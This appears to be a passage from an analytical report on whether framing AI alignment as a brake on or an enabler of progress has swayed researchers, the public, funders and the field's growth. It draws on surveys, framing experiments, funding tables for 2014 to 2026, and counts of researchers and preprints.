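Participants mostly preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers. In their comments, they asked for evidence and the views of AI researchers, and complained about philosophy, speculation and appeals to fear. But Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. People discussing the results online worried that gentle introductions would win approval and then draw researchers into work that does little about the worst dangers. One pointed out that an article on an unrelated topic could have won, because participants never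 reported how much each reading had changed their minds. Others replied that someone who starts thinking about a related problem may be more open to the stronger claims a few months later.

The study also cannot separate participants' reactions to an article from their reactions to its author. Giving the same article to different people under different names, as one reader suggested, would have tested this. Participants scored Russell's essay as a whole, so its middling rank shows little about how they judged its fusion comparison.

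### What conversations changed

Earlier in 2022, Gates had interviewed 97 AI researchers individually about the future of AI and its risks. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, so its release cannot explain these answers. However, there was no comparison group, and people may exaggerate the effect of a long, friendly conversation when the interviewer's team asks about it.

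Of the 55 interviewees who discussed working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. That share overstates interest among all 97 interviewees, because Gates was less likely to raise the subject with people who had rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. This fits Russell's 2014 complaint about the missing technical framework.

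Some interviewees dismissed the alignment problem because they expected ordinary AI development to solve it. Their view is close to the prerequisite framing, but it discourages people from joining the field, because a researcher can reasonably assume that whoever builds the AI will take care of safety.

### Whether experts think safety slows progress

Many AI researchers wanted more safety research well before ChatGPT. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences for a survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and 524 responded. The survey asked how much AI safety should be prioritised "relative to today", and 68% chose more. In a similar survey in 2016, the figure was 49%.

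The two surveys defined safety differently, so some of the rise may be a framing effect. The 2019 definition was making AI "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what its operator intends, and few engineers would oppose these goals. AI also improved a great deal in the three years between the surveys, which may have contributed to the rise. Respondents did not have to say what they would give up for more safety research, and they were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities. Neither survey was early enough to show whether the 2015 letter had changed anyone's mind.

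Only one of the expert studies assigned readings at random. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Each participant read one of four texts:

- an excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"
- an old warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies
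- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI
- a Wired article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk, as a baseline

The participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. They found Russell's excerpt the most plausible, and their answers moved slightly towards concern, but no text had a statistically significant effect. 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per text, so a comparison of their later answers would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. A study of this size could miss a useful framing effect. None of the texts was chosen to present alignment as a brake or an enabler.

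One of Field's statements concerns the brake framing. Only 17% of respondents agreed that "safety work often slows important progress and wastes time". The statement combines two claims, so someone who thinks safety work slows AI but is worth the delay would have to disagree. The result shows that few respondents shared the complaint, but not how many thought safety work slows progress. Respondents in industry disagreed most strongly, though there were fewer than 20 of them.

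People inside the safety field disagreed about which message had done harm. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews conducted with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, who could name any mistakes they thought the field had made. Some mentioned putting people off with extreme views or advocating an unhelpful pause. Others thought the field had started a race by supporting the leading AI companies. The sample included nobody from MIRI, an organisation several interviewees criticised, and the interviews recorded opinions about what worked rather than measuring it.

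### The public's choice between safety and innovation

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, relied on governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. Because the researchers varied these features at random, they could calculate how much each affected people's choices.

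People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation roughly 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. That was about four times the effect of the other features. The preference appeared in every country surveyed, although in China it was too small to be statistically significant. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly, and officials and investors may do the same if they resemble them.

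In Change Research's March 2025 poll of American voters, *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62% wanted strict rules to make AI safe and fair "even if it slows innovation", while 20% preferred fewer rules.

Neither study let participants choose a policy that promoted safety and innovation together, so both assume the trade-off that the enabler framings deny. They show that many people will accept a brake, but not whether people would support safety more strongly if they thought it helped AI advance. Both studies also concern regulation, and a voter who wants strict rules for companies may have no opinion about funding alignment research.

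Wording can change public opinion about AI. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, presented AI to some Americans as social progress and to others as a Pandora's box. The first group was more supportive. Polls on pausing AI research show a smaller difference, which may also come from wording. In one survey of 2,444 American adults, 51% supported a pause, compared with 58–61% in YouGov's polls, which described the pause less neutrally.

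The danger a campaigner mentions may matter as well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The messages varied the harm but not the relationship between safety and progress, so the result cannot settle whether to present alignment as a brake. It does suggest a problem for alignment researchers, since many of them are motivated by existential risk, which moves the public least.

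A proper test of the framings would be fairly easy to run. Suppose 60% of researchers would support an alignment grant under one description and 50% under another. A study would need nearly 400 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. At the response rate Zhang and colleagues achieved, that means emailing about 4,500 authors.

### Money from 2014 to 2026

No single funding series covers the whole period. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated spending from 2014 to 2016, including some by companies, and forecast spending for 2017. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* added up the main funders' grants for 2024. The 2025 and 2026 totals in the table below, which count some money twice, are sums of the figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list kept by the crowdfunding platform Manifund.

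Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the largest funder for most of this period. Its early figures come from *A genealogy of AI safety* and cover technical research. The last three come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and also include security and efforts to bring people into the field.

| Year | Event | Whole field | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving |
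|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | | $1.75m | – |
| 2015 | Open letter (January) | $3.3m | $1.2m |
| 2016 | | $6.6m | – |
| 2017 | | $10.5m (forecast) | $43.2m |
| 2021 | | – | $81.7m |
| 2022 | ChatGPT (November) | – | – |
| 2023 | Pause letter (March) | – | $46m |
| 2024 | | $111m | $168m |
| 2025 | | $566m | $351m |
| 2026 | Hugging Face attack (July), Amodei's call to slow down (September) | $1.85bn (expected) | Over $1bn (expected) |

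The 2016 rise in spending is the one most likely to reflect the 2015 letter. Spending had already doubled in 2015, but mainly because MIRI grew and a few company researchers took up the subject. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* assumes that recipients of the letter's grants spent none of the money in 2015 and 37% of it in 2016. The grants totaled about $7 million, so this spending would account for $2.6 million of the $3.3 million increase in 2016. Even then, the framing could have contributed only by helping to attract the grant money.

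The next jump came mostly from one grant to OpenAI, which made up $30 million of Open Philanthropy's $43.2 million in 2017. ChatGPT and the pause letter did not produce an immediate jump. In 2023, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at $46 million, well below the technical total for 2021. The comparison is rough because funders often record the whole of a multi-year grant in the year they make it. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 had also removed a donor that gave about $32 million that year.

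Grants for AI governance grew at a faster rate in 2022 than in 2023, according to the figures in *A genealogy of AI safety*. They rose from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.3 million in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month, and then to $18.4 million in 2023. The paper nevertheless claims that AI governance "exploded after ChatGPT".

Funding for the whole field appears to have grown fivefold between 2024 and 2025, largely because the two totals counted different things. The 2024 total includes only $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, which itself reports $168 million. With Open Philanthropy's own figures for both years, the total rises from about $216 million in 2024 to $508 million in 2025, or about 2.4 times as much. Some of that increase is still artificial, because the 2025 total includes donors that the 2024 total left out.

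Funding rose sharply in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than it committed in all of 2025. One grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, is about 90 times what the whole field spent in 2014.

Coefficient Giving began speeding up its decisions in the spring, before OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face in July, though the incident may have encouraged some of these August grants. It attributes the urgency to the prospect of new donors, whose money the field should be ready to use, and to signs that very powerful AI could arrive within a few years, such as rapid progress in capabilities and AI companies' growing revenue. It does not mention any change in how people describe alignment.

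Its other programmes support this explanation. Between 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving's AI grants grew 2.1 times and its biosecurity grants 2.2 times, and both have more than doubled again in 2026. It is also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare. A new framing of alignment would not increase donations for farm animals. (Biosecurity is a weaker comparison, because fear of AI-designed pathogens may have increased those grants too.)

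New wealth probably matters too. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and the main constraint is a shortage of people who can find good projects. If much of this money comes from shares in AI companies, the industry's growth is funding work on the risks it creates.

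The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a smaller funder whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, openly favours brakes on AI such as speed limits and off-switches. Manifund gives the fund's totals as $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The total rose to $64 million in 2026, but $29 million of that year's main round came from Dustin Moskovitz, who also pays for most of Coefficient Giving's work. Tallinn gave $34 million, about what the fund had given the year before, so his giving did not increase much as the case for slowing AI became popular.

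These totals exclude most of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Some of the 2026 money will go to work other than alignment research. For example, the OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of the expected total, and its programme also covers biological threats, hacking and AI's effects on young people.

### Researchers and papers

In 2014 almost everyone in the field worked at MIRI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By the end of 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, but most were tiny. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* counted seven research fellows at MIRI, the largest technical group, and the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers at DeepMind.

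Later estimates, based largely on organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages, are as follows:

| Year | Technical safety researchers | People in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 300 | About 100 |
| 2025 | About 600 | About 500 |

Technical research grew by about 26% a year and non-technical work by about 71%. That difference fits the brake framing, since the pause letter and the arguments that followed gave people more reason to campaign than to run experiments. It also fits government interest in AI after ChatGPT, which created policy jobs regardless of views on a pause. The true difference is probably smaller, because later counts repeatedly include people whom earlier ones missed.

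Neither estimate supports the idea that framing alignment as useful drew in a large influx of researchers. OpenAI's staff grew from about 300 in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. One reader of the estimates guessed that capabilities research as a whole was growing by 30–40% a year. At 35%, technical safety's share of the combined safety and capabilities workforce would have fallen by nearly a fifth in three years, even as its numbers doubled.

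Publications tell a different story. *A genealogy of AI safety* counted preprints that mention particular topics:

| Topic | 2021 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 25 | 1,777 | 71 times |
| Interpretability methods | 69 | 657 | 9.5 times |

The number of machine-learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, which would be a fourfold increase over the same period. Both topics therefore gained a larger share of the literature, although the counts do not measure the overall share of AI papers that concern safety.

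RLHF fits the accelerant framing in that it spread because it made AI more useful. But most people who now write about it may not consider it safety research. Interpretability is better evidence of growing interest in alignment, because it has done less for products. Its growth owes little to the donors in these records, who gave only about $1 million for it. Companies, universities and governments must have paid for most of the work, and researchers may also have taken it up because they found it interesting.

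Applications to training programmes would be a better guide to recruitment than headcounts or papers, because they show how many people want to join the field, while a headcount depends on how many the field can afford to employ. However, no consistent yearly count of applications goes back to 2014.
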